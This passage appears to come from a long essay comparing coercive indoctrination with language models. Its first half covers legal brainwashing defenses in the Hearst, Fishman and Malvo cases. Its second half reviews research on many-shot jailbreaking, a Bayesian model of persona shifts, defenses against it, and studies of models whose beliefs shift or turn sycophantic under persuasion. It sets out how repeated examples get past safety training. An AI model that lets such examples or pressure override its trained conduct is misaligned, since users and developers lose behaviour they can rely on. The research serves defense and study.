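Tiffany, a philosopher, also wants to use existing defenses but puts less weight on disease. *Conceptualizing Coercive Indoctrination in Moral and Legal Philosophy* (Tiffany, 2022) starts from the idea that people who do wrong without knowing it are to blame only if they are to blame for not knowing. A man who shoots someone because he reasonably mistakes their toy gun for a real one may have a defense on this basis. So may someone whose mental illness keeps him from understanding that his act is wrong.

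Tiffany would extend these defenses to people whose ignorance results from "diminished situational control", meaning that their circumstances, rather than a mental defect, denied them a fair opportunity to avoid it. The defendant would have to prove that she didn't recognise the crime as wrong, and that coercion or manipulation had denied her a fair opportunity to do so. Dr. Vincent might have met the second condition in his Shanghai cell, where everyone he could talk to insisted that he was a spy and nobody could bring him news that contradicted them.

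This is a better answer to Dressler than Delgado's. The environmentalist who kills polluters usually could have read or talked to people who disagreed with him, so he gets no excuse even though other people caused his beliefs. A prisoner who couldn't do either might get one. It is harder to decide about people who were isolated from other views throughout their upbringing. A boy whose family raised him to steal, and kept him away from anyone who thought stealing was wrong, may have had less opportunity to know better than a woman kidnapped at nineteen. Excusing him too would bring the law much closer to the defense of severe deprivation that Delgado proposed in 1985.

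Tiffany also considers an objection based on tracing, the view held by many philosophers that we can blame someone for a wrong done in ignorance if the ignorance traces back to an earlier choice for which he was to blame. A man who joins a violent sect despite his friends' warnings may be unable to judge clearly a year later, but he could when he joined. The objection has little force at first against a kidnapping victim. It would have more against Hearst by the time she drove across the country with Jack Scott, because she could have bought a newspaper or telephoned her parents on the way.

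The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whom Ferzan quotes, made a similar suggestion. He thought Hearst should have a defense because she lacked a "fair chance" to test what her captors had taught her against her other beliefs, and then adopt it as her own or reject it. Most people do this over the course of childhood. Hearst robbed the Hibernia Bank less than two weeks after announcing that she had joined the SLA, so Moore's proposal would help her most with that crime. It would help her less with each month that followed, though it doesn't specify how much time would count as a fair chance.

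### What the public would punish

Paul Robinson, a criminal law scholar, started from what ordinary people think. In *Indoctrination and Social Influence as a Defense to Crime* (Robinson, 2021), written with Lindsay Holcomb, he tells the story of Richard Tenneson, a Minnesota farm boy taken prisoner in Korea who was among the Americans who refused to go home. Robinson thinks Tenneson had sincerely adopted his captors' beliefs. If so, he might have had a duress defense for what he did while they were abusing him, but not for what he did afterwards. A clinician examining him then would have found no compulsion, illness or loss of self-control.

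Yet many Americans didn't want to punish such men. According to Robinson, the public protested so strongly against the courts-martial that Army prosecutors sometimes carried firearms to court and went in by the back door. When cases later passed to the Justice Department, it declined to prosecute because it expected juries to feel the same way. He argues that when the law keeps convicting people the public thinks blameless, it loses moral credibility and people become less willing to obey it. Even someone who cares only about preventing crime therefore has a reason to recognise a defense.

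Robinson's survey evidence comes from a study in which law students ranked cases of indoctrination from less to more blameworthy and discussed their reasons. He used the rankings and reasons to build a framework of five questions, which he turned into a draft statute. A defendant would have to show that she was indoctrinated, that this caused the offense, and that nobody could reasonably have expected her to resist. The last requirement covers three of the five questions. The table sets out what a jury would have had to consider if Hearst had used this defense for the bank robbery.

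| Robinson's question | What it would have turned on in Hearst's case |
|---|---|
| Was she indoctrinated? | Whether she ever believed what she said on the tapes |
| Should she have resisted the indoctrination? | What one can expect of a nineteen-year-old after weeks blindfolded in a closet |
| Did the indoctrination cause the offense? | Whether she would have joined such a group anyway, as Kozol suggested |
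| Should she have reverted before the offense? | Whether the days between her joining and the robbery gave her any chance to |
| Should she have resisted the offense despite the indoctrination? | Whether even a believer should refuse to point a gun at bank customers |

The framework's questions are the right ones, but three of the five contain the word "should", and the answers to those decide the case. Dressler asked why a captive's history excuses her when a poor man's doesn't excuse him. Robinson would let jurors decide what they can reasonably expect of each. This is workable, since juries already decide what a reasonable person would do under duress, but it passes the difficulty to jurors without resolving it.

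The evidence about public opinion is also limited. The students were studying law, and Robinson fitted the framework to their judgments, so their agreement with it can't confirm it. Public sympathy for the prisoners was not universal, as the success of Kinkead's book suggests. Emory, citing Delgado, reports that in 1975 about 90 percent of the public thought Hearst was guilty and should go to prison. After more details of her treatment came out, nearly half favored parole or a pardon. But a person can favor parole or a pardon and still think the jury should convict, so the polls are at least as consistent with public support for a lighter sentence as with support for an acquittal.

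### Expert testimony after Hearst

While scholars argued about what the law should be, defendants needed judges to admit expert testimony before a jury could consider brainwashing. Hearst's judge had let her psychiatrists testify, but fourteen years later the same federal district court took a stricter view of such testimony in *United States v. Fishman* (1990).

A grand jury indicted Steven Fishman on eleven counts of mail fraud for allegedly obtaining settlement money from shareholder lawsuits under false pretenses between 1983 and 1988. He gave notice of an insanity defense and claimed that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. He wanted to call Margaret Singer, who had worked with West on the Hearst case, and Richard Ofshe, a social psychologist. Singer would have testified that Fishman was already suggestible and eccentric, and that the Church's techniques had helped push him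 into a delusional view of reality that lasted at least five years. Ofshe would have described the alleged programme of influence. The prosecutors replied that Fishman had joined the Church only in 1986, after most of the alleged frauds.

The judge, Lowell Jensen, applied the *Frye* test, named after a 1923 case, which required a scientific theory to be generally accepted in its field before an expert could present it to a jury. He did not question the experts' standing. He also rejected the prosecutors' argument that Lifton and Schein both treated physical force as essential to thought reform, noting that Schein's definition included people whom social or psychological forces kept from leaving. The theory at issue was Singer and Ofshe's narrower claim that a religious group can overcome a person's free will without using or threatening force, and that they could tell how much pressure this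 would take for a particular personality.

Jensen found no general acceptance of this. Psychologists and sociologists had sent the court statements on both sides, so he gave more weight to the positions of their professional associations. In 1987 the American Psychological Association had argued, in a brief it signed in another case, that Singer's theory was not a meaningful scientific concept. It soon withdrew its name, but only because it was waiting for a report from a task force that Singer chaired. It later rejected the report for lacking scientific merit. The American Sociological Association signed a similar brief in 1989 and also withdrew, without endorsing either side. Lifton had written that he didn't think the law was the best way to deal with cults.

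Jensen also reasoned that nobody can observe free will directly, so a psychologist has to infer coercion from how much a situation narrows what people do. Almost everyone gives money to a mugger with a knife, so we conclude that the knife is coercive. Only some people give to a harmless beggar, so we don't conclude that begging is coercive. He thought persuasion without force was more like begging, and that scientists had no agreed way to measure whether such persuasion took away anyone's freedom.

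Jensen granted the prosecutors' motion only in part. Fishman could still offer expert evidence about his own state of mind, but he could not use the theory that Scientology had brainwashed him. The comparison with the mugger also limits the ruling. Hearst's captors had guns and kept her in a closet, and Jensen's reasoning would not necessarily have excluded testimony about the effects of such treatment. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts with a broader inquiry into whether a theory is reliable, but a theory that no one can measure or test is unlikely to do well under that inquiry either.

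Jurors might well have been receptive to Singer and Ofshe. Emory cites a 1997 survey of 383 registered voters in which about 78 percent agreed that a person can be brainwashed without being held captive. She takes this as a reason for the law to recognise brainwashing, but it could equally be a reason for judges to be careful, since most jurors would already believe the part of the theory for which the experts had the least support.

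Jensen also pointed out that Congress narrowed the federal insanity defense in 1984. A defendant must now prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that a *severe* mental disease or defect kept him from appreciating what he was doing or that it was wrong. Being unable to control himself is no longer enough. Emory's proposal depends on a broad definition of mental disease, so it would have little chance in a federal court unless Congress changed the statute.

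A defendant who gets evidence of brainwashing before a jury still has to attach it to some defense. The federal appeals court in Chicago described the problem in *Oswald v. Bertrand* (2004), a murder case in which a son said his father had brainwashed him into the crimes. In a passage that Emory quotes, the court said that brainwashing was probably not recognised as a separate defense, that an exception for conspirators barred the son from using it as a form of coercion, and that a jury was unlikely to be persuaded that it had left him unable to form an intent to kill.

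Courts outside the United States have been no more receptive. *Contemporary Uses of the Brainwashing Concept 2000 to Mid 2007* describes the Japanese trials of members of Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A lower court spared one member, Yoshihiro Inoue, who had repented of his crimes, but the Tokyo High Court sentenced him to death in 2004. The journalist Yoshifu Arita complained that Japanese judges treated these crimes like any others and based the punishment on the number of people killed.

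### The defense of Lee Boyd Malvo

The best-known American test of a brainwashing defense since Hearst was the 2003 trial of Lee Boyd Malvo. In the autumn of 2002, Malvo, who was seventeen, and John Allen Muhammad, an Army veteran, shot thirteen people around Washington, apparently at random, and killed ten of them. Muhammad had taken Malvo in after the boy's mother abandoned him, and treated him as a son. Malvo's lawyers pleaded insanity and argued that brainwashing had made him insane.

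According to Emory, their experts testified that Muhammad had isolated Malvo, controlled his food and sleep, made him watch violent videos, trained him to shoot and convinced him that a race war was coming. They compared Malvo to a child soldier. One expert, the psychiatrist Diane Schetky, said the indoctrination had left him with a dissociative disorder, a condition in which a person's identity, memory or awareness becomes fragmented. PsychiatryOnline reports her view that he had "no sense of identity apart from Muhammad." Malvo told her that he had been desperate to fill a void in his life and ready to die for Muhammad.

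Malvo had once put a loaded gun to his own head but couldn't pull the trigger. Prosecutors argued that he was suicidal because he knew Muhammad's plans were horribly wrong, which was powerful evidence under an insanity test that asks whether the accused knew right from wrong. The episode also suggests that Malvo had not been completely converted, and that loyalty to Muhammad moved him more than belief in the race war did. A prosecution psychologist called the relationship idol worship and said Malvo had chosen it. He also implied that the defense had re-educated Malvo much as Muhammad allegedly had.

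On 18 December 2003 the jury convicted Malvo of terrorism and capital murder. Four days later, in *The Strategy Behind Raising a Weak Insanity Defense in the Malvo Case*, Cassel (2003) called the evidence of insanity thin but thought the lawyers had been right to present it, because it might still save Malvo's life. Tiffany notes that some observers believed the lawyers had never expected an acquittal and had pleaded insanity so that the jurors would hear about Malvo's childhood and Muhammad's influence before they chose a sentence.

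The jury sentenced him to life in prison without parole instead of death. Nobody can be sure the evidence of brainwashing made the difference, since the jurors also knew how young he had been. But the law provided for this evidence at sentencing, as it had not at the earlier stage. The Model Penal Code's list of mitigating factors in capital cases includes acting "under the domination of another person," with no requirement of mental disease or an immediate threat. Dressler might not have objected to this use of the evidence. Ferzan notes that he was sympathetic to partial mitigation for people like Hearst and opposed only a full excuse. Emory thinks mitigation alone undervalues the defense, since it still treats a victim as a criminal.

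Malvo later pleaded guilty to six more murders in Maryland and received six further life sentences. He also agreed to testify against Muhammad.

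## Many-shot prompting: changing a model's conduct by repeated examples

Dr. Vincent's captors pressured him for three years, but a language model can begin to answer as a different character after reading a few pages, even if they contain no argument, threat or instruction. In many-shot prompting, someone places dozens or hundreds of example exchanges in the context, and the model continues their pattern. Most uses are harmless. For instance, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next English word.

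### What researchers found in 2024

According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a model could take in about as much text as a long essay at the start of 2023, but a year later some could take in several long novels, which left room for hundreds of examples. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested what happens when the examples show conduct that the developer has trained the model to avoid. (A jailbreak is a way around such training.) Anthropic's Claude 2.0 still behaved as trained after five examples but consistently continued the unwanted pattern after 256. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral also changed, and about 128 examples were enough to make every model in the comparison answer personality questions as a malicious character would. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

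The change was also regular. Anil and colleagues tracked the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the unwanted answer, a number that falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. As the examples accumulated, this number fell along a power law, which means roughly that each doubling of the examples cut it by the same proportion. Harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, followed the same kind of curve. Larger models, which tend to learn faster from examples, often needed fewer of them to change. These results suggest that the unwanted change comes from the same general ability that lets a model pick up a translation task. If so, a developer might not be able to prevent the change without damaging that ability.

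### A prior weighed against evidence

Suppose a woman is almost sure that her new colleague is shy. One loud joke at lunch won't change her mind, but thirty in a month probably will. She can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, to work out how much to revise her belief. She takes her starting odds that the colleague is loud rather than shy, called the prior, and multiplies them by how many times more likely the jokes would be from a loud person than from a shy one.

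Bigelow and colleagues apply this to many-shot prompting. Training leaves the model with strong starting odds in favor of its default character. Each example in which the assistant answers like a psychopath then counts as evidence that this assistant is one. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, which gives a short formula:

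log-odds = b + g × N^(1−a)

N is the number of examples, and b is the starting log-odds of the new conduct, which is negative if training has made that conduct unlikely. The weight of the evidence is g, and a is a discount for repetition. If a is zero, every example counts equally, and if it is between zero and one, each example adds less than the one before.

Bigelow and colleagues added the discount to match earlier experiments rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule. They began by assuming that a hypothesis loses support in proportion to the number of examples that contradict it. Every example in their own experiments fit the new persona and contradicted the default one, so the evidence for the new persona should have grown linearly. The earlier experiments, including those of Anil and colleagues, had found slower growth.

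Their own final equation writes g and a as Greek letters and has one more term, for activation steering. This is a different way of changing a model's conduct, in which researchers add a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations. Without it the extra term is zero, and the equation is the one above. (An intermediate equation in the paper prints both terms with minus signs, which on the usual definitions would make examples reduce the new conduct, but the final equation and the results agree with the version here.)

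### A worked example

The numbers in this example don't describe any real model. Let b be −6, g be 1 and a be 0.5, so the log-odds are −6 plus the square root of the number of examples. After 4 examples the log-odds are −4, a probability of about 2 percent. After 36 examples they are 0, a probability of 50 percent. The last column shows a model whose training gave it a stronger prior against the same conduct.

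| Examples in the context | Probability of the new conduct, b = −6 | Probability of the new conduct, b = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 12% | 2% |
| 36 | 50% | 12% |
| 64 | 88% | 50% |
| 100 | 98% | 88% |

Most of the change in the middle column happens between 16 and 64 examples. A developer who tested this model with four examples would see it behave almost perfectly and might wrongly conclude that examples don't affect it.

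The stronger prior moves the midpoint from 36 examples to 64. In general, the midpoint is (−b/g)^(1/(1−a)), which is finite for any negative b as long as g is above zero and a is below one. So a stronger prior delays the change but doesn't prevent it. The delay may be enough for a developer if the midpoint is more examples than a context can hold, but contexts have been getting longer.

Reducing g can have a larger effect. If the first model's g falls from 1 to 0.5, its midpoint moves from 36 to 144, and if g falls to zero, no number of examples will change its conduct. The effect of safety training therefore depends heavily on whether it alters b or g.

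### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The answer that fit the persona was "yes" for half and "no" for the rest, so a model couldn't do well just by learning to say yes. The main tests used three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and contexts of up to 128 examples, with 100 random sequences at each length.

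The probability of a persona-matching answer rose along an S-shaped curve, as the formula predicts. On data that Bigelow and colleagues had not used to fit the formula, the correlation between predicted and observed behavior averaged 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma across the five personas.

This test is easier than it sounds. Bigelow and colleagues also applied activation steering at many strengths, and they held out only some of those strengths. They fitted the formula to data for the same personas and the same numbers of examples, so it only had to predict behavior at the missing strengths. The formula also has four adjustable parameters, and almost any S-shaped curve will correlate well with data that go from near zero to near one. Predicting the midpoint is harder, and the correlation there was still 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

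The formula also fit Llama-3.1-70B, a model almost nine times as large as the main one, with a correlation of 0.98. That model began to match the personas after only a few examples, which supports the earlier finding that larger models change faster. For traits the models were already inclined to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87. Because the formula's numbers come from observed behavior, a developer can't use it to predict how many examples an untested persona would take.

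### Other curves fit about as well

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared a Bayesian curve with three others, two versions of the power law that Anil and colleagues had used and an S-shaped logistic curve. In their Bayesian curve, each example multiplies the odds by the same factor, however many came before it.

Arora and colleagues first trained toy models to infer which of five artificial sources, each with its own statistical patterns, had produced a string of symbols. They then studied seven real models from the Gemma and Llama families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The table gives each curve's typical error relative to the average value it had to match, so lower is better.

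| Curve | Toy models, fitted to all the data | Toy models, predicted from the first 5% | Real models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

When fitted to all the data, the curves performed almost equally well. The Bayesian curve was best at predicting a toy model's later behavior from its early behavior, which is the prediction someone worried about long contexts would want to make. On the real models, the logistic curve had the lowest average error, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

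Arora and colleagues conclude that these models' behavior is compatible with a Bayesian reading, but they do not claim to have proven that the models are Bayesian learners. The same caution applies to Bigelow and colleagues' formula. It summarizes well how examples affect a model, but its close fit only weakly supports the claim that the model weighs a prior against evidence, because curves that don't assume such weighing fit about as closely.

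### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues measured models at several points during safety training. Supervised training teaches the model from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for giving them. Both made the unwanted conduct less likely at the start, but neither made the model learn more slowly from bad examples. In the formula, training lowered b and left the other terms unchanged.

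Arora and colleagues found much the same when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The trained version began with a lower prior for harmful answers and unwanted personas, but enough examples brought them back. In their toy models, a small amount of supervised training on one source mostly changed the prior. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, altered what the models had learned about all five sources, including the one it was supposed to favor. All four curves also fit worse after it. So the claim that safety training changes only the prior holds for some methods but not others.

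Training can also change what a model learns from the examples. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed examples of an assistant answering harmful requests with examples of it answering ordinary ones. The two kinds were not interchangeable in any of the four models, as they would be if a model learned only that the assistant answers whatever people ask. In Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, ordinary examples made the model less likely to answer a harmful request at the end. Dai and Patel suggest that these examples strengthened the default character, which is harmless as well as helpful.

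In a third model, OLMo-3.1-32B, ordinary examples made no significant difference. OLMo's developer also releases versions from earlier stages of training, so Dai and Patel could look for when this began. After supervised training alone, ordinary examples made the model more likely to answer harmful requests, but this effect disappeared after preference training. A single number for the prior can't describe this change, because preference training changed what the examples were evidence of.

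### Attempts to prevent it

The first attempts to prevent many-shot jailbreaking had mixed results. Anthropic reported that training a model to refuse prompts that looked like these attacks only delayed the change in its conduct. Checking and modifying prompts before the model received them worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61 percent to 2 percent, but it didn't make the model itself any harder to change.

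Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, changed the model itself by training Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 texts. Some were ordinary conversations, and others contained a long run of bad examples followed by a proper reply, so that the model learned to stop following the pattern. They then gave it up to 48 new bad examples and had two other language models judge its answers.

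The original model was very easy to lead into insulting the user. One judge found only 4 percent of its replies appropriate, compared with 100 percent after the extra training. On three sets of harmful requests, the share of appropriate replies rose from 56–79 percent to 96–99 percent. A second judge gave similar figures. In a separate test, software removed the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. This alone was almost enough to stop the harmful answers, but not the insults.

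More importantly, after the extra training, adding examples no longer made the unwanted reply more likely in three of the four sets. In the fourth it still did, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the model would begin to give the unwanted reply at around 256 examples, which would take about four times as much text as they could fit in its context. Anil and colleagues had not achieved this result. Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded because their training texts included attacks with unfamiliar speaker markers.

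The training did little damage to the model's general in-context learning. The model could still learn from examples to label digits as odd or even, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. But in long ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one, apparently because the retrained model explained less. Overall, these results are evidence that developers don't have to choose between a useful model and a stable one, though they come from one small model with a short context.

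Results on newer models are uneven. When Dai and Patel put up to 128 examples before a harmful request, OLMo, Llama and Gemma-4-31B, which was released in 2026, all still shifted strongly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B kept refusing almost throughout. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI had trained it against this kind of prompt, which would fit Ackerman and Panickssery's result. If so, how much repeated examples change a model's behavior depends partly on whether its developer trained it to resist them. All four are open models much smaller than the companies' flagship systems, which may behave differently.

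*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports a simpler defense, in which software adds one fixed example of safe conduct at the end of the context. This made many-shot attacks substantially less successful on both open models and models that companies offer online. It made the models only slightly less useful and added little computing time.

This is hard to explain if a model just adds up the evidence, because one good example against a hundred bad ones should barely move the total. Position seems to matter as well as number. Dai and Patel gave models 32 harmful and 32 ordinary examples in different orders, and the harmful ones had more influence when they came last. The gap between last and first was about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. The formula does not account for order. A different Bayesian formula could, by assuming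 that the assistant in the text may change its behavior, so that its latest conduct is the best guide to its next reply.

### Whether the model believes anything

On the evidence from Bigelow and colleagues alone, a model's "belief" in a persona is just a quantity fitted to its answers, because they don't measure it separately. If the model answers like a psychopath 88 percent of the time, its belief in the psychopathic persona is 88 percent by definition.

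Activation steering provides some evidence that the quantity corresponds to something inside the model. Bigelow and colleagues found that adding the right numbers to the model's calculations, usually in only one or a few layers, shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount however many examples were in the context. This would be expected if the model kept a running estimate of which character it was producing and steering changed the estimate's starting point. But very strong steering made the answers random, and steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, one of the models they tried. Their formula also describes averages over many runs better than single runs.

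Even if the model does estimate what kind of assistant the text contains, that estimate may not be a belief about the persona's subject matter. A model that answers as a nihilist after a hundred examples may have no view on whether life has meaning, just as a reader halfway through a detective novel may be certain that the butler will lie to the inspector without thinking that lying is right. But the model's prediction is also its next answer, so the user gets the same reply whether the model holds the view or only predicts it.

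A model given repeated examples certainly does some copying, but it also seems to respond to their content. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) put a stray word such as "Calculator" in front of a factual question and measured how much this raised the model's score for that word as an answer. The effect more than doubled between the smallest model they tested, with 111 million parameters, and the largest, with 13 billion. When they instead used a false statement, such as that the capital of Germany is Munich, the effect on the largest model was about a quarter of that on the smallest. The larger models were worse at ignoring a meaningless word but better at ignoring a false claim, which suggests that copying and responding to content are different things. The study covered only fairly small models, and because it measured only behavior, it can't show whether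 separate parts of the network produce the two effects.

Dai and Patel also found that Llama could copy the form of the examples while rejecting their conduct. They began every example reply with "Answer:", and Llama used this opening in 87 percent of its refusals. Copying can't explain the personas of Bigelow and colleagues either, because a model that repeated earlier answers would be wrong about half the time. To answer new statements correctly, it has to tell which ones a psychopath would endorse.

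### Whether examples persuade

Persuasion normally gives a person some reason to change, even if the reason is bad or backed by a threat. Vincent's cellmates, for example, argued with him about what counted as spying. A hundred examples of psychopathic answers contain no argument for being a psychopath, only a pattern that the model extends. The model is more like a visitor to an unfamiliar church who stands when everyone else does, because he has learned what people do there without anyone persuading him to do it.

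The examples share one technique with the camps, the use of the target's own record. Chinese captors got a prisoner to make a small statement and then used it to draw him into a larger one. In a many-shot prompt, the earlier replies appear as the assistant's own, though somebody else wrote them. The prisoner could remember what he had meant when he signed, but a model has only its context and training to go on. If neither shows that the replies are forged, the model has no way to tell that it didn't write them.

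For this reason many-shot prompting is a poor match for coercive persuasion as Schein described it, which involved a clash of beliefs and a prisoner who argued back. A long dispute between a user and a model is a closer match. But the experiments with examples show that a model's conduct can change a great deal without any argument, so the arguments may not be the reason a model gives way at the end of a long dispute.

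## Long conversations: persuasion, reading and persona drift

Many people argue with a chatbot for an hour or give it a long document to summarise, though few will ever paste in a hundred example exchanges. In November 2025, Jiayi Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and several colleagues published *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, which reports an experiment on how long conversations and reading affect a model's opinions. Geng summarised it the following March in *The malleable mind* (AIhub, 2026). The researchers asked a model a question, had it talk or read at length, and then asked the same question again.

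### Ten rounds of argument

In one question, street artists want to stage a loud protest in a public square against surveillance. They have a permit to assemble but not the permits for loudspeakers and projections, and the city can't review their application for two weeks. The model had to say without hedging whether the show should go ahead, and rate its agreement from 0 to 100. It then discussed the dilemma for ten rounds with another AI system that took the opposite view. In the debates, the other system could argue in any way. In the persuasion runs, the researchers told it to change the model's mind and assigned it one of five approaches. Other questions were requests that a cautious model might refuse.

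GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated beliefs after debate and 72.7 percent after the most effective kind of persuasion. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9 and 27.2 percent. Claude was stable partly because it often refused the risky requests. It then tended to persuade the other system that they were harmful.

The researchers also tested whether a model would act on its new opinion. They asked it to decide the artists' case as a city official, and a second model classified the decision as for or against the show. Stated beliefs changed early in the conversations, before behavior did.

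Claude changed up to 43.9 percent of its decisions and GPT-5 up to 41.1 percent, so Claude's decisions changed more than its stated beliefs did, while GPT-5's changed less. The study's abstract describes the changes in behavior as in line with the changes in belief, but its conclusion says they diverge, which fits these figures better. Geng warns in the summary that a model can make different choices while denying any change in its position.

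### Eighty thousand words of politics

In the reading test, each model read and summarised a political text of up to 80,000 words, then answered 51 questions on matters such as gun control and rent control. Seven of the texts counted as conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and seven as progressive, including the first volume of Marx's *Capital*. The researchers only put the texts in the models' context, although the opening of the AIhub summary says they trained Grok 4 on such material.

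The researchers measured behavior by giving the models small jobs with software tools. In one, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny each applicant. The table shows averages of the study's per-text results for the seven texts on each side.

| Model | Stated answers changed, conservative texts | Stated answers changed, progressive texts | Choices changed, conservative texts | Choices changed, progressive texts |
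|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 34% | 20% | 48% | 17% |

Across all fourteen texts, Grok changed 27.2 percent of its stated answers, the most of the four models. GPT-5 changed the fewest, although it had given way far more than Claude when argued with, so a model that resists one kind of influence may not resist another. The researchers think the conservative texts had more effect because the models started out leaning progressive and had further to move.

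Researching a book online had less effect than reading it. Grok changed 47 percent of its stated answers after reading Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, but only 22 percent after researching it. The researchers noticed that the research agents collected short excerpts and summaries instead of long passages, apparently because of copyright restrictions.

### Answers that change without persuasion

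A model chooses its words partly by chance, so it may answer the same question differently when asked twice, even if nothing has happened in between. To measure the arguments' effect, the researchers would have to compare them with a conversation of the same length on a neutral topic. The study doesn't appear to include this comparison.

The omission matters most for the dilemmas. The instructions for writing them asked for several plausible options and no obviously correct answer, and the model then had to pick a side. If a model were inclined 55 to 45 towards letting the artists perform, it would contradict itself about half the time without any persuasion. GPT-5 may be much more consistent than that, but without measuring that consistency, nobody can say how much to subtract from the 54.7 percent.

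The classification of decisions is also coarse. In one example from the study, the model let the show go ahead with a noise limit, a daytime slot and volunteer marshals, and the second model counted this as support. A slightly stricter compromise might have counted as opposition.

GPT-5 changed only one of its 51 stated political answers after reading Burke, and only one after reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. These results are a rough check on how much its answers change by chance, which is evidently not much. When 31 percent of them changed after it read *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative plan for government, the text was very probably the cause.

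Gemini's choices at its small jobs look quite different. It changed between 23 and 33 percent of them after every text, whichever side the text came from. It changed exactly as many after reading Machiavelli's *The Prince* as after *The Conservative Mind*. One would expect this if about a quarter of Gemini's choices vary between runs regardless of what it has read.

The progressive texts changed a fifth of Grok's stated answers but barely changed its average agreement score, so many of the changes probably cancelled out. Several of the conservative texts moved the score a long way, and chance is unlikely to explain that.

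Geng argues in the AIhub summary that the changes aren't noise because they were statistically significant and went in consistent directions. The argument about direction is a good one where it holds, as it does for Grok and the conservative books. But two of the study's main tests compare models or approaches with one another. They can show that GPT-5 changed more than Claude did, but not whether either changed more than it would have if left alone. One of these tests found that neither the model nor the approach made a significant difference to behavior. This could mean that all the approaches worked equally well, or that much of the change had nothing to do with them.

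Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured how meaningless text affects a model's answers. They placed thousands of invented words in front of test questions, asked each question many times, and subtracted the change they would expect from chance. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, because some questions became harder and others easier. Its chance of getting a particular question right changed more, by an average of 1.4 to 4.9 points depending on the test. The largest average among the eight models was 13.6 points. The biggest changes tended to be on questions the model was already unsure about, so its answers to finely balanced dilemmas might be especially unstable. Still, these figures make it unlikely that irrelevant text alone would reverse half of a model's opinions.

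*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), a later study, has a better design for separating pressure from chance. It gives a model a first-person story and a verdict the model has supposedly already reached, then adds one of 13 lines that challenge or press the model. In two comparisons, the user instead makes a neutral remark or asks for the final answer. Any difference from these comparisons can reasonably count as an effect of the pressure.

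*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tried to persuade a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, of various claims and then had it do research on the web. The runs looked much alike whether or not the persuasion had succeeded, with the model making slightly more searches than it did when nobody had tried to persuade it. An experimenter who had looked only at the successful runs might have concluded that the new opinion caused the extra searching.

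### When a model ought to change its answer

Even a change that persuasion really caused may be nothing to worry about. A juror who is sure the accused is guilty should change her mind if she hears from another juror that the key witness was in a different city. In the approach that moved GPT-5 most, the persuading system was told to rely on relevant information. If that information was true and new to the conversation, some of that 72.7 percent could reflect good reasoning.

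Good reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the model's changes of mind, because the other system always started from the opposite view. It argued for the permit rules when the model favored the artists, and for the artists when the model favored the rules. The better arguments can't have been against the model's first answer every time, unless its first answers were usually the worse ones. Since the dilemmas were written to have no correct answer, it is more likely that the model was yielding to pressure in either direction.

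An experimenter could test this by starting the same model on each side of a dilemma. If it ends with the same answer both times, it seems to be following the arguments. If it abandons its starting answer both times, the merits of the two sides can hardly explain the change. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* uses this design, planting the verdict "wrong" in one run of a story and "acceptable" in another.

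Geng and colleagues examined what the models were responding to in the books. For ten of the political topics, they removed the sentences most closely related to each topic and had the model read what was left. Grok changed 90 percent of its answers on these topics after reading the intact conservative texts, and still changed 90 percent when the 200 most relevant sentences were removed. The researchers concluded that a text's general outlook mattered more than anything it said about the question.

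This doesn't settle whether Grok was being reasonable. A person who finds Burke persuasive on the dangers of rapid change might become more cautious about rent control, which Burke never discusses, and we wouldn't call that irrational. But the result also fits the simpler explanation that Grok had read a long stretch of conservative prose and continued in the same vein. The software chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, so it may also have missed passages whose relevance was less obvious.

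*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines how a model's internal representation of ideas such as factual truth shifts during a conversation. It cites Geng and colleagues and raises the same doubt about experiments of this kind, asking whether such changes of "belief" alter anything fundamental in the model or only reflect the role it is playing at the time.

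### The Assistant Axis

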